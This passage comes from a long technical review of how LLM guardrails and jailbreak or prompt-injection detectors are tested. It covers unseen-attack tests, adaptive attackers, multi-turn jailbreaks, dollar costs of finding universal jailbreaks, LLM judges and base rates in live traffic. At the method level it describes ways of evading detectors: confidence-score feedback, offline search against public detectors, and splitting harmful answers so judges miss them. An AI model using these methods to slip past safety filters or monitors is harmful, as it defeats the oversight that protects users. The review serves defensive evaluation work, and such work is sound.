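The first two columns show nearly opposite results. Llama Guard moderates harmful content, so it catches requests for such content and misses most attempts to extract a password. PromptGuard 2 looks for attack techniques and does the reverse. Many of the misses therefore reflect what each product is for. "Unseen" also means different things across the columns, because Fomin excluded each dataset from the training of the probe tested on it but had no control over what Meta trained on.

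The judge's 7.1% depends heavily on how its instruction was worded. In a smaller test with four different instructions, the same model caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions and flagged between 0.5% and 18.9% of benign prompts. With an instruction that included three worked examples, it caught 46.0% and flagged 3.5%. The probe caught 68.2% in that test at about the same false-positive rate.

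### Leaving out a family of attacks

Leaving one dataset out of training is a weak test if another dataset contains nearly the same attacks, so Fomin repeated the experiment with whole categories left out. Detection of harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because AdvBench and HarmBench are similar and training on one had helped the probe detect requests from the other. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, the rate fell by only about a point. Detection on one dataset of email attacks rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets in its category were also left out, so the order of severity in the first table is only a tendency.

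Mishra and colleagues left families of multi-turn attacks out of training and got much worse results. CRA-Net did worst on aggregation, where it failed completely, and scored slightly below chance on fragmentation (AUROC 0.447). But it scored a perfect 1.000 on conditioning, because it tracks refusals directly and a decline in refusals looks the same whatever the topic.

The researchers then added two more families to the paraphrased benchmark, so the detector could train on four families instead of two. The average AUROC on the family left out of training rose from 0.384 to 0.628, but the second average includes the two added families. For the original three, the average rose from 0.384 to 0.586, and fragmentation (0.339) and aggregation (0.418) were still worse than chance. Mishra and colleagues therefore do not claim that CRA-Net works on unfamiliar types of attack.

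### Newly written attacks

All the attacks so far came from existing collections, which developers may have trained on. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,445 single prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. The models included versions of Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Most of the new prompts disguise a harmful aim as a business, research or similar request.

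Young reports that every model did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Among the nine models with published figures, the drops range from 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

Much of this drop comes from the mix of prompts. Accuracy also counts benign prompts that pass, and the paper's totals imply that the public set has 800 harmful and 500 benign prompts, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 benign. A filter that never flagged anything would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one, a drop of 31.6 points, even though its detection rate would be zero on both.

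The table shows the drop in detection rate on harmful prompts alone, calculated from the published totals. Each drop is a range because the paper doesn't report how many of the ten new benign prompts each model passed. A negative number means the model did better on the new prompts. WildGuard-7B is missing because its published figures are slightly inconsistent.

| Guardrail | Reported drop in accuracy (points) | Drop in detection rate (points) |
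|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

Four of the eight models still have a large drop, and Qwen3Guard's is as large as reported. But LlamaGuard-3-8B detected about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its reported drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. A small drop also doesn't make a guardrail effective if it misses four in five attacks.

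Young suggests that the large drops may be due to contamination, meaning that developers trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. Nobody compared the prompts with the models' training data. Overall, the models misclassified 56.9% of the jailbreaks that had circulated online in 2022 and 2023, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since those attacks were still hard to catch after years in public. Style is at least as plausible an explanation, because many public prompts ask bluntly for something harmful and the new ones don't.

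A guardrail may also pass some of the new prompts because its definition of harm is narrower than the one used to label them. One published example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and another comes from someone who claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to a database. The people who labelled the prompts agreed closely with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the makers of the guardrails might not have agreed with them.

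### From synthetic to human-written conversations

Mishra and colleagues tested whether multi-turn attack detectors that do well on generated conversations also work on real ones. They assembled 972 conversations with three user turns each, of which 222 are benign ShareGPT chats and 750 are attacks. The attacks, which they describe as human-written, are escalating conversations from *CoSafe* (2024) in which later messages refer back to things mentioned earlier.

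Llama Guard 3-1B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B were both nearly perfect on the synthetic benchmark, with AUROCs of 0.996 and 0.992. On the 972 conversations, Llama Guard fell to 0.695, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. The paper's two headline figures for its own detector come from different models, 0.919 from CRA-Net and 0.929 from CRA-Net DA. Both models were trained only on synthetic conversations.

Mishra and colleagues set CRA-Net's threshold to catch 90% of synthetic attacks. At that threshold, it caught only 20.7% of the CoSafe attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. The detector still ranked most CoSafe attacks above most benign chats, with an AUROC of 0.919, so a new threshold would have helped. A threshold that caught 90% of the CoSafe attacks would have flagged 16.2% of the benign chats.

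The paper also reports that Qwen3Guard flagged every benign chat at the threshold for 90% detection, but this and its AUROC of 0.997 can't both be right. If the detection rate first reaches 90% at a false-positive rate of *x*, the area under the curve is at most 0.9*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 − 0.1*x*. An AUROC of 0.997 therefore requires *x* to be at most 3%.

Even if the 0.997 is correct, it is weaker evidence than it seems. All the attacks come from one source and all the benign chats from another. Fomin's experiment showed that a classifier can easily tell sources apart, so the score may partly reflect differences between the sources. CoSafe has also been public since 2024, so Qwen3Guard's developers could have trained on it.

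Large drops on unseen attacks are common but not universal. The 0.6B version of Qwen3Guard held up on CoSafe, while the 8B version lost more than 50 points on Young's prompts. The versions differ in size, but the results suggest that how well a guardrail generalises depends heavily on which new attacks the tester picks.

### Whether the new set is just harder

A guardrail can do worse on a new set because the attacks are unfamiliar, because they are harder for any guardrail, or because the set is based on a different definition of an attack. Testers have several ways to separate these explanations, but none does so completely.

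The most direct method is to keep the test prompts the same and change only the training data. Fomin's table of six datasets comes close to this. Its two accuracy columns use different samples, but the samples come from the same datasets, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a drop of 25 points. Labelling is harder to rule out, since a probe trained on part of a dataset also learns what its creators regarded as an attack. To check this, a tester could have the same people relabel samples from every dataset without knowing which dataset each sample came from.

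Another control is to run other guardrails on both sets. Zizzo and colleagues tested existing guardrails and their own small classifiers on the same prompts, which came from the collections used to train the classifiers and from collections the classifiers had not seen. Neither group of collections was deliberately held out from the existing guardrails.

| Guardrail | Detection rate, training collections | Detection rate, other collections |
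|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (trained by the researchers) | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| BERT (trained by the researchers) | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-2 (trained by the researchers) | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| Random forest (trained by the researchers) | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 21.7% | 55.1% |

All four of the researchers' own classifiers did worse on the second group of attacks. This suggests that they failed to generalise, but at least part of the fall may be due to harder attacks, because Llama Guard 2's rate fell more than any of theirs. However, Granite Guardian did slightly better on the second group, and ProtectAI's rate more than doubled. Difficulty depends on what a guardrail looks for, so a tester can't work out one correction and apply it to every product, and a reference guardrail is useful only if it resembles the one under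 test.

The detection rate also doesn't reflect changes in false positives. DeBERTa's detection rate fell by only 5.3 points, but its published precision implies that its false-positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%.

The cleanest control would be to have one group of people write all the attacks and then choose at random which ones the developers may see. Apart from chance, the two sets would be equally hard and labelled the same way, so any difference in detection rate would come from the developers having seen one of them. Recht and colleagues did something similar when they rebuilt ImageNet by its original procedure. Such a test contains no new techniques, so it can show how far developers have overfitted to their attack set, but not how well the guardrail would detect an attack that nobody in the group thought of.

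### How an unseen set gets used up

A test set is no longer unseen once its results influence a decision. This happened to a small degree in both leave-one-out studies. For each language model, Fomin chose which layer's activations to use partly by accuracy on the left-out datasets, and for Llama that accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across layers. Mishra and colleagues lowered a training parameter of CRA-Net DA from 0.3 to 0.1 for the five-family benchmark, which raised its average AUROC on missing families from 0.465 to 0.647. The ordinary CRA-Net scored 0.628, so CRA-Net DA's lead could easily be a result of that change.

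Developers use up a test set much faster when they patch individual misses. Keeping the prompts secret makes a set last longer, but other researchers then can't check whether the prompts are labeled correctly. Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, which also makes it harder for developers to train on them.

Leave-one-out scores are also limited because they measure a training method rather than a finished product. After testing 17 probes, each trained without one of the 17 datasets, a developer would normally train the final guardrail on all 17 datasets, leaving none to test it on.

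The attacks in these tests are new to the guardrail, but they are still fixed. Fomin points out that leaving out datasets measures how well a guardrail performs when the source of the data changes, and that one that performs well may still be vulnerable to someone who designs attacks to evade it.

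## Live attackers who react to what is blocked

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static from adaptive attackers by their access to the target. A static attacker writes the attack in advance and never queries the target, while an adaptive attacker sends an attack, observes what the system does, including what the guardrail blocks, and revises the attack, often many times.

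The per-turn detection rate means much less against an adaptive attacker. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until one attempt works, and every failed attempt fails because the guardrail flags it. If success takes 20 attempts on average, the guardrail flags 95% of hostile turns. If it takes 100, the guardrail flags 99%. The attacker succeeds in every campaign in both cases. The any-turn rule doesn't help, because nearly every campaign contains a flagged turn as well as a successful one.

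In a fixed attack set, the tester decides how many hostile turns there are. With a live attacker, that number depends on how long the guardrail keeps blocking attacks and how soon the attacker gives up. The campaign is a more natural unit because it has one outcome, however many turns it takes. Testers therefore usually measure whether the attacker succeeded and how much effort it took.

### Attempts, queries and money

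Success within *k* attempts is the share of campaigns in which at least one of the first *k* attempts reaches the goal. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that attempt *i* succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, the formula for repeated turns becomes:

success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ)

If the attacker learns nothing and every attempt has a 2% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 18% of the time. If the attacker learns from each failure and the chance rises by two points per attempt, from 2% to 20%, at least one succeeds 69% of the time. The chance can also fall over a series of campaigns, because attackers achieve the easy goals early and only the hard ones are left.

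Queries to first success is the number of messages the attacker sends, up to and including the first one that works. An attempt can take several queries if it is a conversation. Campaigns that never succeed have no finite value, which causes the same problem as missed attacks do for time to detection. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ran 15 conversations of up to ten rounds between an attacking model and three target models. Four attacks succeeded, three in the first round and one in the second, so the reported average is 1.25 rounds. That average leaves out the 11 conversations in which the attacker failed. Over all 15, the median is more than ten rounds.

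Cost to first success measures the effort in money, usually the price of the queries and sometimes the attacker's working time. It is normally an average, and many attackers will pay less. If every attempt has the same small chance of success, about 63% of attackers succeed before they spend the average amount.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best-known test of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used far more computing power than the original tests, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

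Only some of the 12 are guardrails. Others change the model's instructions or retrain the model. Four are stand-alone detectors. The automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. After each attempt, the attacker saw the detector's confidence score as well as whether it had raised a flag. The score helps an attacker much more than the flag does, because it shows how close a blocked attempt came to passing.

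MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the model a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when they knew exactly how it worked.

These rates measure success against the detector and the model together, so in each successful case the detector passed the final attack. They don't show how many earlier attempts the detector flagged. An operator who cuts off access after a few flags might have stopped many of these campaigns early. But if the detector is public, an attacker can download it, search for an attack it doesn't flag, and send only that one, so the operator would see no flags.

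Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants in 100%. The participants' result counts a scenario as broken if any one of them broke it, so a single participant would presumably have done worse.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures don't rank the defences. They generally tested each defence on its original benchmark, using the attack they thought most likely to work. They also gave the attacker a large computing budget, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. PIGuard's 71% is therefore weak evidence that it is better than the other three detectors. The study does show that a defence with an attack success rate near zero on fixed attacks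 can have a rate above 90% against a determined attacker. The researchers still think detectors are worth using, since they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks.

### Measuring the gap between static and adaptive attacks

He and colleagues tried to measure the gap under more uniform conditions. They tested seven defences, including PromptGuard and PIGuard, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data it reads. The attackers saw only how the whole system behaved. For each defence, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful of six adaptive ones.

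With Qwen3-4B as the agent's model, the average attack success rate across defences rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against the defences with the best static results, including PIGuard. These rates are well below those reported by Nasr and colleagues, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the attacker and the model as well as the defence.

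The two rates come from different sets of cases. The static attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40 because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have cost too much. The researchers call the 40 cases a "vulnerable subset" and rebuilt it for each model. If these 40 cases are easier to attack, some of the gap between the two rates comes from how the cases were chosen.

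Taking the best of six attacks also inflates the rate, just as keeping the best of many guardrail versions does. If the six attacks were independent and equally strong, this would add about 10 points with 40 cases and a true rate of 40%, but about 2.5 points with 420 cases and a true rate of 20%. The real inflation is probably smaller, but it could account for a good part of a 20-point gap. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would remove the difference in cases, and rerunning the best attack on new cases would remove the inflation.

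He and colleagues use the gap to argue for their defence, RETA, which trains the model to check each action against the user's task. Each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than any static test could provide, but the six attacks also become a kind of fixed test once developers design for them. Nasr and colleagues say that developers shouldn't treat automated attacks as a target.

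### More turns or more tries

Many studies find that attacks over several turns succeed more often than single messages. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had people attack defences over several turns. More than 70% of the attacks succeeded, while the reported success rates of automated single-turn attacks on the same defences were in single digits. The comparison changes two things, because the attackers were human and had more turns. They published the results as a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, which has 2,912 prompts in 537 attacks and is one of the datasets in the BAGEL test.

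Part of the advantage may come from extra tries. If ten unrelated messages each have a 10% chance of success, at least one will succeed about 65% of the time. A tester who compares a ten-turn conversation with one message could mistake this for the effect of gradual persuasion. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that splits multi-turn attacks into their parts, similarly notes that one method may beat another because it has better prompts, makes better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or has a larger search budget. To separate the effect of persuasion from that of extra tries, the tester has to give the single-message attacker the same number of tries.

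In Owiredu-Ashley's 15 conversations, persistence added little. Only one attack succeeded after an initial refusal, and none succeeded after the second round. The targets' replies generally became less compliant in later rounds. This isn't strong evidence that persistence fails, because there were so few conversations and the attacker was trained only on single messages.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a much larger comparison from the security vendor Cisco, tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table shows attack success rates for eight of the models, rounded to whole percentages.

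| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24% | 43% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

The rankings differ considerably between the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest success rate in the single-turn test and the lowest in the multi-turn test. Success rates for all three Nova models were much lower in the multi-turn test, while those for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning rose by more than 50 points.

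The reversal for the Nova models may depend on whether successes are counted per attack or per conversation. The multi-turn rate is per attack, and each conversation contains about 4.8 attacks on average. If successes were independent, Nova Lite's rate of 29% per attack would mean that about 80% of conversations contained at least one success, more than its single-turn rate of 64%. If successes were concentrated in a few conversations, the share could be as low as about 29%. It is therefore unclear whether an attacker does better against Nova Lite with a whole conversation or with one message.

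Small differences in the multi-turn ranking mean little. Each model faced about 466 attacks, so a rate of 12% has a margin of error of about 3 points, and six of the models have rates between 11% and 14%. Conley and Chang also took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them.

The single-turn prompts and multi-turn attacks may also have different goals. Cisco deliberately included prompts that often succeed, so the difference between the two rates doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. Gibbs and colleagues kept the content nearly identical in both formats, so their experiment isolates that effect better, though it is much smaller and older.

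Conley and Chang tested the models without external guardrails, so their figures aren't detection rates. Cisco also sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in showing that models need them. But the results make it plausible that two guardrails would also swap ranks when attackers can send more than one message, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a ranking based on single messages will hold.

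### What it costs to find an attack that works

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate robustness in dollars. Their research nonprofit, FAR.AI, ran the same attacks against four leading models with the developers' safeguards in place. They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests in five areas, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The researchers called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

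They built the attacks by combining 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. They generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the components for another 500. Testing every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so they first tried each one on eight requests per area. If it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on 24, and if it again succeeded on half, they tried it on all 72.

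| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random | Universal attacks among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that change in response to the target's answers, so their test is a large static one that also puts a price on finding a working attack. An attacker who learns from each refusal could probably find one for less money. They also sent each request ten times without any attack and counted it as a success if the model complied at least once. Grok 4.5 complied with 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

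The dollar figures depend heavily on how one defines the search. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber area at $24. The technical report defines the average cost as total spending divided by the number of universal attacks found. It also estimates that an attacker would pay $206 to find and confirm one such attack for the same model and area. The estimate rises to $954 if the attacker skips the cheap first check and fully tests every candidate.

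The formula behind the second and third estimates is roughly:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy factor

An attacker tests each candidate attack on eight requests, then tests those that pass on another 95. The total of 103 is enough to be fairly sure that an attack is universal. If an attempt costs $0.02 and a tenth of candidates pass the first check, the average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, or $0.35. If one candidate in 100 is universal, the attacker spends $35 on average to find one.

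The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful attacks resemble each other. With a factor of 2, the $35 becomes $70. This adjustment is debatable, because if 63 of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who picks at random needs about 16 picks on average, whether the 63 are copies of one idea or 63 different ones. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block all the copies with one fix.

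The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such combinations would. The formula implies that the bound should vary with the price per attempt and the number of attempts per candidate, but the report gives about $14,200 for every case where the search found no universal attack, with or without the first check. The bound is therefore safer to treat as a sign that this search found nothing than as the price of attacking either model.

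The announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area tested. The technical report doesn't support this, because it requires success in only one area and found no universal attack on Grok 4.5 in biology.

### Who decides that an attack has succeeded

Live tests produce far more replies than people can read, so testers usually use another language model to judge which attacks succeeded. Owiredu-Ashley used the three target models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, as the judges. Each judge scored every reply from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and an attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave it 4 or more.

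The judges disagreed mostly about whether a reply deserved a 1 or a 2, which doesn't affect the success rate. All three scored each of the four successful attacks at least 4. Owiredu-Ashley plausibly argues that a single judge is less reliable than a panel. But the study had no human labels, so it measured only how often the judges agreed, and models with similar training might make the same mistakes. Each model also judged its own replies, and the sample was too small to tell whether this made the scores more lenient.

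The judges saw only the latest reply. If an attacker collects a harmful answer in harmless-looking pieces, a judge could give every piece a low score and record the attack as a failure.

Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 replies. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those error rates applied evenly to every attack, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the 75% threshold, so the counts of 63 and 18 universal attacks are probably too low. The counts of zero seem more reliable, because the researchers checked 100 random replies from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review found no successes that the judge had missed.

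The human labels were also uncertain. Reviewers who saw neither verdict relabelled the 84 replies on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, and they reversed the human label in 18 cases. Rechecking only the disagreements can make the judge look better but never worse, because a reply that the judge and the first human label both got wrong still counts as an agreement.

False positives matter more in a long campaign. If a judge wrongly accepts 2.3% of failed attempts and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 failed attempts is about 90%. A search program that uses the judge's score as feedback may even find attacks that the judge wrongly accepts instead of attacks that work on the target. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. Missed successes distort the result in the other direction, because the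 attacker continues after reaching the goal, which inflates the recorded number of queries.

### When the result depends on the attacker

The main objection to live tests is that they measure the attacker's skill as well as the guardrail, and that nobody can repeat them exactly. FAR.AI's test supports this objection. Combinations chosen by an expert were universal about 12 times as often as random ones against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro. One person chose all 500 expert combinations, and another expert might have done better or worse.

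An automated attacker can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target. Owiredu-Ashley trained an attacking model because GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. In early trials, the new model gradually drifted from its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the target for its insights. An evaluation that recorded only the outcome would have counted this as the target successfully resisting the attack.

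In the main experiment, the attacking model refused to write an attack three times, always against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Owiredu-Ashley describes this as three of ten possible turns, but the published averages work out to 41 rounds across the five conversations with Gemini. Refusals took up about 7% of the attacker's turns, so they are a smaller problem than the paper suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in two of five conversations, and the other two models failed in one each. Chance is a bigger problem than the refusals, because with five conversations an observed rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 77%.

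The usual way to make tests with live attackers comparable is to fix the attacker's budget. A tester can state in advance how many attempts, how much money and how much time the attacker gets, and what the attacker knows about the guardrail. Another tester with the same budget won't produce the same conversations but can check whether the success rate is similar. Comparing products from different vendors also requires, at a minimum, that the budgets be equal.

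Some evidence suggests that comparisons can be more stable than the numbers behind them. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their cost formula, the dollar amounts changed several-fold but the order of the models stayed the same. Random and expert attacks also gave very similar rankings of the weakest combinations of model and area (a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations for Grok and Gemini). Both sets of attacks used the same components, though, so an attacker with a different approach could produce a different order.

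Limiting the number of attempts doesn't control for the attacker's skill. A hundred attempts by a beginner and a hundred by a specialist are very different tests, so testers should use several attackers and report the spread of their results. A successful attack is also stronger evidence than a failed one. If a mediocre attacker gets through in ten attempts, the guardrail is weak at that budget, but if the attacker fails, it may only mean that they weren't good enough.

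Reporting the success rate at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts, also helps. An operator who closes an account at the third flag can look mainly at the first few attempts, while one who lets users retry freely needs the rate at 100 attempts.

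## What deployed traffic can and cannot show

A test with live attackers relies on people the tester recruited. Once a guardrail is deployed, the operator also has logs of everyone who uses the product, including any real attackers. Reviewers can read the flagged conversations and decide which were attacks, so logs are a good source for measuring false alarms. They are a poor source for measuring the detection rate, because the attacks the guardrail missed stay unlabelled among the benign conversations.

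If *π* is the share of conversations that are attacks, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the guardrail flags this share of all conversations:

flag rate = *π* × *r* + (1 − *π*) × *f*

Suppose reviewers read every flag from a million conversations and confirm 908 attacks. They then know that *π* × *r* is 0.0908%, but they don't know *π* or *r* separately. There may have been 1,000 attacks with a detection rate of 90.8%, or 9,080 attacks with a detection rate of 10%. The false-positive rate, *f*, is much easier to find. Nearly all the conversations are benign, so the operator can closely estimate *f* by dividing the number of false flags by the total number of conversations. Even without a review, *f* can't be much higher than the flag rate.

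### Why most flags can be wrong

Corll's phrase-matching filter caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of benign conversations, and 81.5% of its flags were correct. This precision depends on the share of conversations that are attacks, which was 5.5% in the test and is probably far lower in ordinary traffic. Corll nevertheless takes it as evidence that the filter is specific enough for production. The table applies the same detection and false-positive rates to a million conversations.

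| Share of conversations that are attacks | Attacks flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 49,949 | 11,360 | 81.5% |
| 1% | 9,082 | 11,900 | 43.3% |
| 0.1% | 908 | 12,009 | 7.0% |
| 0.01% | 91 | 12,020 | 0.8% |

If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, about 13 flags in 14 are false alarms. A better detection rate would barely help, since catching every attack would raise the share of correct flags to only 7.7%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1.2% to about 0.09%.

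People who look only at a detector's error rates tend to overlook this effect, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined it in systems that search computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that catches all 20 of those records and wrongly flags one benign record in 100,000 raises about 10 false alarms a day, so two thirds of its alarms are correct. With a detection rate of 70% and the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are correct.

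To estimate the workload, Axelsson treated every ten records as one event. At 100 false alarms a day, even a detector that caught every attack would add only two real alarms, so about 2% of alarms would be correct. He expected security staff would soon learn to ignore all the alarms. His traffic figures were assumptions, but the conclusion holds for any rare attack.

The problem also arises when the unit is a user. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, hackers are so rare that a user who sets off an alarm may still be more likely to be an ordinary user than a hacker. Acting on every alarm is then costly, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes rules, called waiting-time policies, for responding to alarms.

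Waiting for a second flag can make it much more likely that a flagged account belongs to an attacker. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, all of whose conversations are attacks, and Corll's rates apply independently to each conversation. The chance that an account belongs to an attacker is 7% if one conversation is checked and flagged, and 85% if two are checked and both are flagged. The true chance after two flags would be lower than 85%, because false alarms probably cluster by user as they do within a conversation.

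### Looking for the misses

Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations can reveal missed attacks, but it takes a lot of reading when misses are rare. In the earlier example of a million conversations with 1,000 attacks, Corll's rates imply 92 misses among about 987,000 unflagged conversations, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about one. At a minute per conversation, one person would need about four working weeks to read the sample and would have a 39% chance of finding no misses.

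If the reviewers found exactly one miss, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of misses would run from about 3 to 550. With 908 confirmed attacks, the detection rate could then be anywhere between 62% and 99.7%. To estimate the number of misses to within 20%, the reviewers would have to read about half of the unflagged conversations.

Labelling errors make this worse, because the base-rate effect applies to the reviewers too. If they wrongly label one benign conversation in 1,000 as an attack, the sample will contain about ten false misses and one real one. Scaling up from that sample gives an estimate of nearly 1,100 misses and a detection rate of 46%, when the guardrail actually catches 90.8% of attacks.

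Operators can avoid the search by planting test attacks in live traffic, since they know how many they sent. With 1,000 planted attacks and a detection rate near 90%, the standard error is under one percentage point. The test also covers the guardrail's real settings and any faults in how the product passes text to it. But planted attacks have all the weaknesses of a fixed attack set.

Reviewers can also sample by score, reading more of the conversations that came close to the threshold. Suppose 80 of the 92 misses are among the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged conversations. If reviewers read 5,000 from that group and 5,000 from the rest, they will find about 40 misses in the first group and can estimate its total fairly well. In the rest, each conversation they read represents about 195 conversations. They will probably find none of the 12 misses there, but there is a 6% chance that they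 find at least one, and each one found would add about 195 to the estimate. Weighting makes the estimate correct on average, but it is least reliable for attacks that the guardrail scored as harmless.

A second detector can also search the traffic. Reviewers confirm the attacks it finds, then check what share of them the guardrail had also flagged. If the second detector finds 500 of the 1,000 attacks, and its detections are independent of the guardrail's, the guardrail will have flagged about 454 of those 500, which gives the correct rate of 90.8%. If the same attacks are easy for both to detect, the overlap might be 490, which raises the estimate to 98%. Attacks that both miss don't enter the calculation.

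The second detector should therefore work as differently as possible from the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several filters built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on attacks by hired testers. The larger of two separate classifier models produced scores that correlated more closely with the smaller one's than with a linear probe's. A probe is thus a better check on a classifier than a second classifier is. It is still far from independent, because the probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of data.

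The last method is a shadow deployment, in which a new version scores live traffic alongside the old one, but its flags have no effect on users. This gives the new version's flag rate on real traffic before it can wrongly block anyone. It can also show the ratio of the two detection rates, because both versions score the same attacks, even though the number of attacks is unknown. If reviewers confirm 908 attacks among the old version's flags and 950 among the new version's, the new detection rate is 4.6% higher in relative terms. That would mean a rise from 90.8% to 95.0% if there were 1,000 attacks, or from 45.4% to 47.5% if there were 2,000.

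The ratio tends to favour the new version. Attackers have had time to learn what the old version blocks and to avoid it, but they have had no feedback from the new one. The old version's blocks also cut some attacks short, so the new version can't be tested on what would have followed.

### What developers publish

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published figures for filters designed for their own products. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic filter against jailbreaks, and Cunningham and colleagues describe its successor, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The developers' own researchers made all the measurements in the table.

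| Source | Published figure | Unit | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | Conversation | 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai |
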